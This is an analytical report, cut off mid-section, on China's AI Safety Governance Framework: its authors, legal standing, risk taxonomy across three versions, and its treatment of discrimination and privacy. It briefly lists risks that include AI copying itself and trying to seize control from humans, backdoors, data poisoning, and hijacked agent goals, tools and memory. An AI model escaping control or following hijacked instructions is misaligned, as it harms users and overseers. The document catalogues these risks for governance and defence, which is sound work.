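# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its single list of AI risks

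## What is the AI Safety Governance Framework, and who stands behind it?

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a Chinese policy document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published the first version in September 2024 and has issued a new one every September since. TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. The document consists of principles, a list of risks grouped by type, technical countermeasures, broader governance measures, and guidelines for the people who build, supply and use AI.

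TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists an unusually wide range of safety risks, including outputs that discriminate by ethnicity or religion, leaks of personal data, generated content that threatens "ideological security", AI help for non-experts who want to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves and attempt to "seize control from humans". TC260 uses one Chinese word for all of these, 安全 (anquan), which means both safety and security. In the United States and Britain, largely separate groups work on discrimination and on runaway AI, and they have often been at odds.

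### The institutions and the three versions

The senior body behind the framework is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 is formally a committee of China's national standards administration, but its work on AI follows the CAC's lead. A third body, CNCERT/CC, is the national computer emergency response centre, which normally detects network attacks and coordinates the response to them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes TC260 and CNCERT/CC as organisations under the CAC.

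TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 in Kunming, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan. All three came out during national cybersecurity week, a yearly publicity campaign.

The bodies credited with the framework differ somewhat between versions. TC260 led the work on version 1.0 and gathered comments from across the Chinese AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article that also translates the CAC's announcement of version 2.0. In that announcement, the CAC named CNCERT/CC as the organiser of version 2.0, together with AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, gave the same account in the state newspaper China Daily. CNCERT/CC does not appear in the official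 notice for version 3.0, which 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reprinted. The notice names TC260 as the organiser again and lists two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre.

That may mean little, because the notice names two bodies as examples from a longer list, and CNCERT/CC was still working with TC260 in January 2026. It appeared that month among the drafters of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI. The guide illustrates how the committee works, with officials and the companies they regulate writing the text together. Its drafters include the CAC's data and technology centre, a Shanghai AI research centre, data centres of the health and education ministries, two of the largest state banks, and Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Ant Group.

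The framework had a similar mix of contributors. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list government-linked technical institutes, leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, puts the number of institutes, universities and companies at 26. These lists don't show who argued for which risk or whose arguments failed, so it is safer to read the risk list as what a coalition could agree on under the CAC's supervision than as the private view of the regulator or of the scientists.

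### Legal force

The framework is not law. The CAC presented version 2.0 as a "technical document" of TC260, a category below both legislation and formal national standards. Version 1.0 mostly uses "should" when setting out the duties of developers, providers and users, and attaches no penalties. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note by the American law firm Haynes Boone, described that version as non-binding but helpful guidance.

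Version 3.0 has the same standing. A second Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, notes that the framework is neither a law nor a mandatory standard and sets no deadline for compliance. The article also claims that the CAC already uses the framework to classify risks when it assesses generative AI services. That would give the document considerable practical force, but the article cites no source, and the claim needs to be confirmed against the CAC's own rules.

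The framework clearly supplies material for later rules. Its contents usually pass into national standards, then into rules for particular industries, and then into companies' practices. In an early example, TC260 used version 1.0 to call for standards on labelling AI output, and Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards were in effect by October 2025. They compare the framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does.

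The regulator also has a reason to like a document without legal force. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to make new binding rules after issuing those on generative AI, and that the yearly framework let it keep its influence through TC260 in the meantime. A technical document is also easy to revise. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a style of governance that "runs alongside" the technology (随行伴跑) and adjusts as it goes. Geopolitechs' account is now somewhat dated, since China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. But the framework itself still has no legal force. A risk's inclusion on the list is evidence that officials and experts think it worth naming, but nobody is obliged to act on it without a separate rule.

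### Foreign or Chinese readers

How much the list shows about Chinese policy depends partly on whom TC260 wrote it for. If it was mainly for foreign diplomats, the entries on weapons and runaway AI might be there to make a good impression. If it was mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, those entries are better evidence of what the authorities worry about and may regulate next.

There is evidence that the framework is meant for a foreign audience. TC260 wrote version 1.0 "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative", the Chinese government's proposal for how countries should govern AI together. The committee published an official English text with it and with later versions. It also called for an international AI institution within the United Nations framework and for study of an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more say. The government also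 uses the document abroad. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited the new framework on 15 September 2026, the day after the release of version 3.0, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. They point to the standards that grew out of the first version and to the launch of the second at the CAC's cybersecurity week, a thoroughly Chinese event. The government could have presented the framework to the world at the UN General Assembly the following week, but instead used that meeting to announce a vaguer initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. In their view, the framework is also meant to lead by example and offer other countries a worked-out Chinese approach,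 but not to lay the basis for any particular international agreement.

The text of version 1.0 supports the view that the framework was written for a domestic audience rather than for foreign governments. TC260 warns that staff of government agencies may paste internal data into AI services, and advises users in key sectors to choose high-security passwords and turn on multi-factor authentication.

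The publicity for version 3.0 also focuses mostly on domestic concerns. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre discussed gaps in domestic compliance testing, such as poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. Another speaker, from a cybersecurity industry alliance, wanted industry bodies to collect case studies for organisations that buy and use AI. The report turns to the rest of the world only towards the end, where Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies called China's approach a practical reference for AI governance worldwide. Guo's remarks a day after the launch show that the framework has become useful in diplomacy, but not that diplomacy is its purpose, so Carnegie's 2025 judgement still looks right for the 2026 version.

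### The words 安全 and 伦理

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and context normally makes clear which one the speaker means. In English, "safety" usually means freedom from accidents, such as a car crash or a model giving dangerous medical advice, while "security" usually means protection against someone, such as a thief, a hacker or a hostile state.

The framework's context often doesn't settle whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". The first sentence of section 1 in version 3.0 uses the word five times. One clause, 坚持发展和安全并重, calls for equal weight on development and 安全. The official English text of version 1.0 translates the matching line as "equal emphasis on development and security", which sounds like a national strategy to build the industry and protect the country. With "safety" instead, it would sound like engineering advice to test a product as seriously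 as one builds it. Slightly later in the same sentence, 安全 appears again in 人工智能安全风险, which the official English of version 1.0 translates as "AI safety risks". If that said "security", a reader would expect espionage and sabotage and be surprised to find a biased algorithm on the list.

TC260's own translators seem to have found it hard to choose between "safety" and "security". One heading in version 1.0 reads "Safety and security risks", and a passage on emergency response distinguishes "AI safety hazards" from "AI security threats". The entry on generated content uses "safety" for citizens' lives and property and "security" for the nation and ideology, all in one sentence. Outside translations also vary. Haynes Boone put "Security" in the framework's title, where the official English has "Safety". Geopolitechs translated officials' stated aim for version 2.0 as consensus on "AI safety,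 ethics, and governance", while *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, has "AI security, ethics, and regulation".

None of these translation choices is wrong, but the English title is weak evidence of what TC260 means. The word "safety" doesn't show that the committee means what an alignment researcher in California or London would mean by it, and a translation that uses "security" doesn't show that the committee cares only about threats to the state.

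The word for ethics, 伦理 (lunli), can also mislead English-speaking readers, because its range differs from that of "AI ethics" in English. In version 1.0, the heading "Ethical risks" covers discrimination and unequal access to AI, which those readers would expect. It also covers disruption of the "traditional social order", including changed views on employment, fertility and education, and the danger that AI becomes uncontrollable. A team at Fudan University, 杨, 陈 and colleagues (2026), also uses 伦理 in the title of a report on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence").

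TC260 asks developers to carry out science and technology ethics reviews, but other parts of the government also work on AI ethics (伦理). In July 2026 the industry ministry guided an international action plan on the subject. *China unveils international AI ethics governance action plan at Shanghai conference* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the plan, which covers the whole life cycle of AI systems, tiered control of risks, and protection for women, children, the elderly and the disabled. The first two subjects overlap heavily with TC260's, although the plan uses the word "ethics" and comes under a different ministry.

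### The ethics–safety split

In English-language debate, "AI ethics" and "AI safety" often name two camps. The first studies harms that AI systems do now, including hiring or lending software that treats groups unfairly, surveillance, the use of people's data and work without consent, and the power of the companies that profit. Many in this camp argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people already hurt, and that it flatters the companies by making their products sound almost omnipotent. The second camp works on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, chiefly its use to make weapons and the loss of human control over it. Its members answer that such a catastrophe could be irreversible and would harm everyone, including the people the ethics camp wants to protect, and that preparation has to begin before the danger is plain. Many researchers care about both sets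 of problems, and some tools, such as methods for explaining a model's decisions, help with both. But the camps developed with different funders, conferences and vocabularies, and their disputes have at times been bitter.

One hopeful reading of China's single list is that AI ethics and AI safety have less reason to divide into camps when one committee puts discrimination and runaway AI in the same document, under the same word. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. The Standard carried his remarks in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If he is right, how a list arranges risks could matter as much as which risks it includes.

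A less flattering claim about the framework is that its entries coexist without conflict because the state's priorities rank above all of them. On this view, fairness to individuals and control over advanced AI matter only as far as they serve political stability and national strength. The first OhmyNews commentary comes close to this view, suggesting that the danger for the United States is technology that escapes human control, while for China it is technology that escapes the order of state and society.

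The two claims could both be true, because a state could keep ethics and safety from dividing by ranking its own interests above both. They could also both be false, if Chinese researchers and ministries separate ethics work from safety work despite TC260's single list, and if some protections for individuals hold even when they are inconvenient to the state.

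## How does the framework sort its risks, and how has the sorting changed?

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) sorts AI risks into 13 inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and 13 application risks, which come from how people use it. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 keep both classes and add a third, derivative risks, for wider effects on society, the environment and humanity.

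The main change in 2025 was the addition of a class of derivative risks, which some summaries miss. Version 1.0, from 2024, has no such class and no entry on electricity, and it mentions employment only in passing, under "Ethical risks". Geopolitechs mistakenly gives version 1.0 all three classes, with job losses and the electricity use of data centres as examples of derivative risks.

### The 26 entries of version 1.0

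In shortened form, the entries are:

| Class | Heading | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks (13) | Models and algorithms (6) | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; poor robustness; stealing and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
| | Data (4) | Illegal collection and use of data; improper content and poisoning in training data; unregulated annotation of training data; data leakage |
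| | AI systems (3) | Defects and backdoors; computing infrastructure security; supply chain security |
| Application risks (13) | Cyberspace (5) | Information and content safety; confusing facts, misleading users and bypassing authentication; information leaks through improper use; abuse for cyberattacks; security flaws passed on through model reuse |
| | Real world (3) | Traditional economic and social security risks; illegal and criminal activities; misuse of dual-use items and technologies |
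| | Cognitive (2) | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| | Ethical (3) | Social discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; challenges to the traditional social order; AI becoming uncontrollable |

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or someone interferes with it. An adversarial attack uses inputs crafted to mislead a model, and a backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker can trigger later. Annotation means labelling training examples. An "information cocoon" forms when a personalised service keeps showing people content that matches their existing preferences. "Cognitive warfare" means using fake or extremist content to sway the public and interfere in other countries. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses.

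### Sorting by where a risk arises

TC260 sorts risks by origin, "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". It classifies a risk as inherent if it comes from a flaw in a model, dataset or computing system, and as an application risk if it comes from misuse, abuse or malicious use. The classification doesn't depend on how severe the harm is, whom it affects or when it occurs, so a wrong bus time and a wrong drug dose can both count as "unreliable output".

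Sorting risks by origin probably suits a standards committee. A standard has to specify what to build, test or repair, and knowing where a fault originated often helps identify who can fix it. A list sorted by severity would be more useful to a minister deciding which risks to spend money on first.

However, the rule holds only at the top level. TC260 divides inherent risks by component, but application risks by where their effects appear: in networks, in the physical world and the economy, in people's minds, or in social and ethical life. A fault in one component can have effects in all of these places, so the same harm often appears more than once. The entry on unreliable output is entirely about hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact. TC260 warns of hallucinations again under real-world risks, in self-driving and medical diagnosis, and lists false information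 under the cyberspace entry on content safety. Similarly, TC260 puts automated cyberattacks under cyberspace but "cyber weapons", which also find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, under the real-world entry on dual-use technology.

The rule also groups very different dangers together. "Ethical risks" range from discrimination to AI that seizes control, and the heading on AI systems lists software backdoors alongside foreign export restrictions on chips. The export entry is hard to justify as an inherent risk under TC260's own rule, because the danger comes from another government's trade policy and not from a defect in the technology, even if dependence on imported chips is arguably a weakness of the system. TC260 has kept the entry among the inherent risks, and OhmyNews singles it out as the most noteworthy clause in version 3.0.

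### From a risk to a countermeasure

Version 1.0 ends with a table that links each risk to recommended measures. TC260 lists the paragraph numbers of technical countermeasures for each of the 26 risks, and assigns broader governance measures to groups of risks. For instance, the six model and algorithm risks share two governance measures, and all 13 application risks share five.

A developer worried about unreliable output would find two technical countermeasures in that row:

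- Paragraph 4.1.1(a) calls for AI systems that are easier to explain and predict, with clear accounts of their internal structure, reasoning and results.
- Paragraph 4.1.1(b) calls for secure development standards, from design through to maintenance, that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible and make models more robust.

The governance column adds research on explainability, including ways to correct errors in AI decisions. TC260 also proposes a "responsible AI R&D and application system", which includes ethics review, better training data and practical guidance for developers.

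This advice is sensible but very general. TC260 sets no acceptable error rate and prescribes no test. Better explainability may help an engineer find out why a model invented a fact, but it won't necessarily stop the model from inventing another. The document's most direct measure, paragraph 4.2.3(a), calls for technical means to "identify unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs", but the table links that paragraph only to cognitive warfare.

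The developer would also have to look beyond the table for advice on dealing with the people who receive the output, because the table has no column for it. TC260 gives this advice in its separate safety guidelines. It tells service providers to make sure that users understand how accurate a product is. It tells users in key sectors not to rely completely on AI, to record cases where staff reject its decisions, and to be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. For a hospital, these may be the document's most useful instructions on hallucination.

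Several other rows pair risks with unsuitable countermeasures, at least in the official English text. The entry on economic and social security covers failures in transport, finance and medicine, but its only technical countermeasure is 4.2.2(b), on tracing the end use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. The preceding paragraph, on limiting services to a preset scope, fits much better, so this could be a numbering error. The table lists protection against tampering as the countermeasure for unlabelled AI output that misleads users. The technical advice to label output is in a different paragraph, which TC260 pairs with defects and backdoors. Protection against tampering is also the only technical countermeasure for the abuse of AI in cyberattacks, although an attacker can ask a model that hasn't been tampered with to write malicious code.

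The table is therefore a useful index, but a company that implemented only the paragraphs beside each risk would miss important measures. The table also doesn't show which risks to deal with first.

### 2025: derivative risks and life-cycle guidelines

Version 2.0 kept the overall structure and added the class of derivative risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, this class covers the wider effects of large-scale AI use, such as job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation.

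Adding a class for side effects filled a gap in the sorting rule. In version 1.0, TC260 traced risks either to technical flaws or to misuse, abuse and malicious use, but some risks involve neither. For example, a company can replace half its staff with a model that works as intended, without breaking any rule. A data centre can strain the local electricity supply even when it runs without faults.

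Much of the material in the new class probably came from version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, only a few more than the 26 in version 1.0. Some subjects in SESEC's description, such as bias and effects on employment, had already appeared under "Ethical risks". TC260 seems to have expanded these subjects and separated them from risks that come directly from using a product.

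The list also changed in how it covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Version 1.0 already had an entry on security flaws that pass from a general-purpose foundation model to the products built on it. Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 covered the topic much more fully and warned that criminals could more easily train malicious models. The matching countermeasure was weak, because TC260 only called for better assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Such assessment might help a company choose a safer model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who had already downloaded one.

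TC260 also rearranged the safety guidelines. Version 1.0 had separate lists for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and general users. Version 2.0 groups the guidelines by stage of an AI system's life: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Geopolitechs gives examples from each stage. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and deployers should check external tools for vulnerabilities. Operators should keep logs and watermark AI output, and users should avoid entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much.

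The life-cycle arrangement helps a company that adapts a model, builds a product on it and uses the product itself, because the company can follow the work from start to finish. For a hospital or a ministry, it is less convenient than version 1.0, which gave users in key sectors nine recommendations of their own in one place. The new arrangement also makes it somewhat harder to see who should act when a problem crosses from one stage to the next.

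In version 1.0, TC260 had already placed risks at every stage from design to maintenance and told developers to make sure that commercial products could return to earlier versions. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, therefore overstates the change by describing the revision as a move from a static list of risks to a method for governing the full life cycle. The advice may well have become more detailed, as both Geopolitechs and SESEC report, but the number of measures doesn't demonstrate it. Geopolitechs counts over 30 measures in the 2025 guidelines, and the 2024 guidelines contain 35 lettered recommendations.

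### 2026: agents, robots and a new appendix

Version 3.0 keeps the three classes and explains them more fully. As information technology, AI has unavoidable technical weaknesses, which create inherent risks. As a tool for raising productivity, it can be misused, which creates application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and may even escape human control. TC260 calls these last effects 衍生 (derivative) risks. The English table of contents translates 衍生 as "secondary" in the heading for the risks themselves and as "derivative" in the heading for the countermeasures.

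The inherent class has grown from 13 entries to 17. TC260 now separates models (four entries) from algorithms (three), and the other entries cover data (seven) and computing facilities and the environment in which AI runs (three). Hallucination has moved to the top of the list. In the new entry, TC260 explains that models fit a complex world from limited data, so their statistical judgements can't be completely reliable. The entry also now covers answers that depart from the context a user has provided. Another new entry covers synthetic data, which AI systems generate for use in training. If developers keep mixing poor synthetic data into training sets, a model can lose rare information, accumulate errors and get worse.

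One entry, on unreliable safety mechanisms, now covers both open and closed models. TC260 warns that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models, and that developers can't send a fix to every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders struggle to inspect safeguards that the developer alone has designed.

The most visible change is in the application class, which now begins with two headings for kinds of AI system. The first is for agents and the second is for embodied AI, such as robots. Each has four entries:

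| | AI agents | Embodied AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abuse of identity and permissions, such as stolen credentials or excessive authority | Errors in sensing the environment, from spoofed signals to a sudden change of light |
| 2 | Faulty reasoning and planning, including misunderstood instructions and hijacked goals | Unsafe physical action in settings such as factories, surgery and transport |
| 3 | Hijacked or poisoned tools, and false data returned by tools | Harm in close contact with people, including emotional dependence and unclear responsibility |
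| 4 | Improperly retained, distorted, contaminated or stolen memory | Failures that spread through groups of machines, such as warehouse robots |

TC260 explains in the preface that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, elaborated in a state television interview that appeared in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that earlier digital technology mostly copied events and information from the physical world into virtual space, while agents can now act in virtual space with consequences in the physical world. This is a good reason to look closely at agents, though physical consequences aren't entirely new to the framework, since version 1.0 already covered failures in self-driving cars and power systems.

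Version 3.0 also has a new appendix on managing agents, which takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about eleven for the entire classification of risks. According to OhmyNews, the appendix recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The commentary aptly compares this to managing staff from hiring to retirement. But it overstates the change when it argues that the unit of governance has moved from the model to the actor, because Version 3.0 still has a long list of risks from models, data and chips, and the agent rules are an addition to it.

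OhmyNews also describes new case studies, including one on a social platform for agents and another on the poisoning of material that AI search tools use. It reports a new section on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, with entry criteria for particular industries. Other items it mentions, including information cocoons, cognitive warfare and the intelligence divide, also appeared in 2024.

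### The three versions compared

The contents of versions 1.0 and 3.0 come from TC260's texts. For version 2.0, the information comes from SESEC, Geopolitechs, and Sheehan and Singer.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | Inherent; application; derivative |
| Entries | 26: 13 inherent and 13 application | Nearly 30 | 17 inherent; 8 application entries for agents and embodied AI alone |
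| Safety guidelines | By actor: model developers; service providers; users in key areas; general users | By stage: research and development; deployment; operation; use | By stage: research and development; development and deployment of applications; operation and management; access and use |
| Grading | A proposal to classify and grade AI systems | Five levels of risk | An appendix of grading principles |
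| Governance measures | Ten, including traceability, supply chain security and emergency response | A section that includes a call for an AI safety assessment system | Five headings, including regulatory sandboxes |
| Additional material | A table linking risks to countermeasures | Principles for trustworthy AI | Appendices on grading, agents and trustworthy AI |

The framework has become more detailed over the three years, but commentators' descriptions are a poor guide to how much any single version changed, because they have presented each revision as the one that made the framework practical. Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a declaration and version 2.0 an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews compared version 2.0 to the legend of a map and called only version 3.0 a manual.

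### How good is the classification?

The framework puts some risks in more than one class, so it fails as a strict taxonomy, and the 2026 headings have made the overlaps worse. In version 3.0, TC260 covers tampering with an agent's memory under data poisoning, an inherent risk, and again under agent memory, an application risk. Faulty plugins for agents appear both among component risks and among the risks of calling tools. TC260 attributes the agent planning risk to limits in the design of an agent's reasoning, which should make it an inherent risk under the sorting rule, but lists it as an application risk because it concerns agents.

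These overlaps aren't necessarily a serious fault. A company may need to protect an agent's memory twice, first by checking the data that enters it and then by restricting what the agent can do with it. Two entries can remind two teams of their parts in that job. But the overlaps make it misleading to count entries. TC260 may have written more entries on a subject because it worries about it more, or only because it has described the same danger in several ways.

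The list has become more complete since 2024, mainly because side effects now have their own class, called derivative risks. These risks vary widely, but the advice on them is short. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, the technical countermeasures for this class begin on page 19, and the governance chapter begins on page 20. Technical measures may be the wrong way to address unemployment or cultural change, but such short advice suggests that TC260 finds it easier to name these effects than to tell engineers what to do about them.

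Other Chinese classifications sort AI risks in different but also reasonable ways. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports on a framework for agents that Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University presented in July 2026. Zhu sorts threats by what they damage: knowledge, then data, accounts and devices, then social groups and institutions, and finally the physical environment. His framework makes it easier to see who or what needs protection, while TC260's is generally better for finding the faulty component.

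The labels also differ between government documents. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued a policy on agents that divides risks into inherent, supply-chain, and "application-derived", as quoted in Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*. TC260's framework includes supply-chain risks in inherent risks and puts application and derivative risks in separate classes. A compliance team can't assume that "inherent" means the same thing in both documents, even though the CAC backs both.

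Some researchers have kept TC260's original two categories and added practical tools. 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, call existing classifications of risks from large language models fragmented. They divide the risks into inherent and application risks, break down real incidents with standard "risk label cards", then score the risks with a method adapted from software security. Their approach suggests that the basic division is useful to specialists, but that assessing a real system also requires case evidence and a way to rank risks.

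TC260 had to arrange its guidelines by either actor or stage in a printed document, but it could also publish them with tags for both, which would be cleaner. *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, takes this approach with more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks. It codes each measure separately by who should carry it out, at what stage, and against which risk, so users can search by role or by stage.

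The classification gives regulators a shared vocabulary and a checklist. Wen told state television that regulators could use version 3.0 as a ruler to measure companies against, even though it has no legal force. In English excerpts from the same interview, published in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he calls it a "benchmark". But most entries in the risk list give no standard to measure against. For example, a regulator can ask whether a company has considered poor explainability, but the entry on it doesn't say how much explanation is enough.

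People close to the work have acknowledged some of the gaps. In 央广网's report on version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that compliance requirements and technical tools were still inadequate for complex risks that cross into data security and personal information protection. These risks fall under several headings at once. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. This system could supply the missing measurements if the assessors agree on what to measure.

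In January 2026, four months after version 2.0, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that industry still urgently needed a comprehensive and systematic framework for action. The academy, a research institute under the industry ministry, was introducing its own framework and had an interest in finding a gap. Even so, its complaint is plausible for much of TC260's list. The appendix on agents comes closest to meeting that need. A developer can check whether an agent has its own identity, whether its permissions exceed its task, and whether a person must approve a dangerous operation, but can't tell when the instruction to keep improving explainability has been met.

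## Where do discrimination, privacy and harm to society stand?

Discrimination and personal data have been on TC260's list since 2024, when about five of the 26 entries touched on each. Wider harm to society got little space in 2024 and much more in 2025. Most of the advice on these subjects is for engineers and covers cleaning data and testing models, with very little for people an AI system has already harmed.

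### Discrimination

In version 1.0, TC260 describes several ways in which discrimination can arise and pairs each with technical countermeasures:

| Entry | How discrimination arises | Main technical countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Model flaw, 3.1.1(b) | Designers build in their own biases, on purpose or not, or use poor data | Development standards that remove as much discrimination as possible |
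| Training data, 3.1.2(b) | The data contain false or biased content, or come from too few kinds of source | Truthful, objective and diverse data, with biased material filtered out |
| Labelling, 3.1.2(c) | Annotators lack skill or clear guidelines, or make mistakes | The same rules on data |
| Content, 3.2.1(a) | AI output spreads discrimination and bias | Protection of the model against tampering |
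| Ethics, 3.2.4(a) | Someone uses AI to sort people by behaviour, status or personality and treats the groups differently | Filtered training data and checks on output |

Most of these entries treat discrimination as an accidental defect that a careful engineer can remove. The ethical entry differs because it covers AI that may work exactly as its owner wants. TC260 warns there of "systematical and structural social discrimination", which is close to how critics who focus on AI's present harms describe the problem. But the countermeasure is again to filter data and check output, which won't stop an owner who wants to sort people.

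TC260 also names different groups in different passages. The entry on model flaws mentions ethnicity, religion, nationality and region. The countermeasure to the ethical entry, 4.2.4(a), adds gender, age, occupation and health, and leaves the list open with "among others". A developer who read only the first passage might test a model for bias against ethnic minorities but not against women or older people.

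TC260 wants developers to use truthful training data and filter out biased data. These aims can conflict. A bank's lending records may accurately record unfair decisions, so checking them for errors won't reveal the bias. Deleting the unfair decisions doesn't necessarily help either, because the model may then have too few examples from the group the bank turned away.

TC260 also doesn't define discrimination or say how large a difference between groups is acceptable. One possible test compares the share of each group that a model accepts, and another compares how often it wrongly rejects qualified people in each group. If the groups differ in their qualifications on paper, a model can pass one test and fail the other, so a developer who can choose the test has some control over the result.

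In version 3.0, TC260 names no groups in its main entry on bias, 2.1.2(b), which makes the list less useful as a checklist. But the entry describes the cause of bias better, now pointing to the choice of features (the facts about a person that a system considers) and the weight each one gets. It also mentions unfair decisions alongside unfair design and output, whereas the 2024 entry gave discriminatory content as its example. The new wording suits a model that rejects loan or job applications, which may discriminate without ever producing offensive text.

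The entries on biased data and poor labelling remain in version 3.0, and the new entry on synthetic data includes a warning that existing bias can build up when models learn from AI-generated material. Shortly before the release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, told a press conference that diverse data sources can introduce discrimination, according to *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In 2024, TC260 had blamed a lack of diversity. Both can be right, since a wide range of sources may fill gaps and also bring in prejudiced material, but a developer needs to know which problem a particular dataset has.

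### Privacy

Two of the data entries in version 1.0 directly cover personal information. In entry 3.1.2(a), TC260 warns about companies that collect training data, or data from conversations with users, without consent. Entry 3.1.2(d) covers leaks caused by careless processing, unauthorised access, attacks and "deceptive interactions", which presumably means tricking a model into revealing what it has learned.

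Entry 3.2.1(c), on staff who paste internal data into AI services, is mainly about protecting "work secrets, business secrets and other sensitive business data". It doesn't mention people whose personal data is exposed, such as a patient whose file a hospital clerk pastes in.

The countermeasures contain the strongest language on individual rights. In 4.1.2(a), TC260 tells developers to follow the rules on personal information at every step from collection to deletion, and to fully ensure users' legal rights, including the rights "to control, to be informed, and to choose". Laws and regulations already grant these rights, so TC260 is pointing to existing protections rather than adding new ones. It also describes them as rights of users, but many people whose information ends up in training data have never used the product, and 4.1.2(a) doesn't specify what they can demand.

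Paragraph 4.2.3(b) adds another useful protection by calling for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that analyze users' questions to profile their identity, preferences and "personal mindset". It is easy to miss because TC260 put it under cognitive risks, as the countermeasure to information cocoons. But its use is wider than that, since anyone who has asked a chatbot about an illness or a debt has reason to want it.

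TC260 leaves some precautions to the public, advising general users to read the terms of service, avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily, and stay away from products that don't respect privacy principles. This advice is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't help a patient or a job applicant, because somebody else chose the system and entered the data.

Version 3.0 is better on privacy in a few ways. In 2.1.3(e), TC260 explains that sensitive information can remain hidden in a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A company that deletes a record from its database may therefore still hold traces of it in any model trained on that record. TC260 also warns that people may be able to recover the original data from synthetic data, which developers often use to avoid handling real records.

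Entry 2.1.3(f) covers a different harm, in which a model gives inaccurate or incomplete information about a person and damages that person's rights or interests. For example, a chatbot might tell a school that a teacher has a criminal record when she has none. In version 1.0, this harm could only come under the general risks of hallucination or false content. The 2026 entry is about the person the output describes, who needn't be a user.

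### Jobs, resources, learning and emotional dependence

Version 1.0 covers work mainly in entry 3.2.4(b), on the traditional social order, which hardly concerns workers. Sheehan and Singer call its reference to labour brief and ambiguous. The technical countermeasures TC260 pairs with it are filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, neither of which would help someone who had lost a job.

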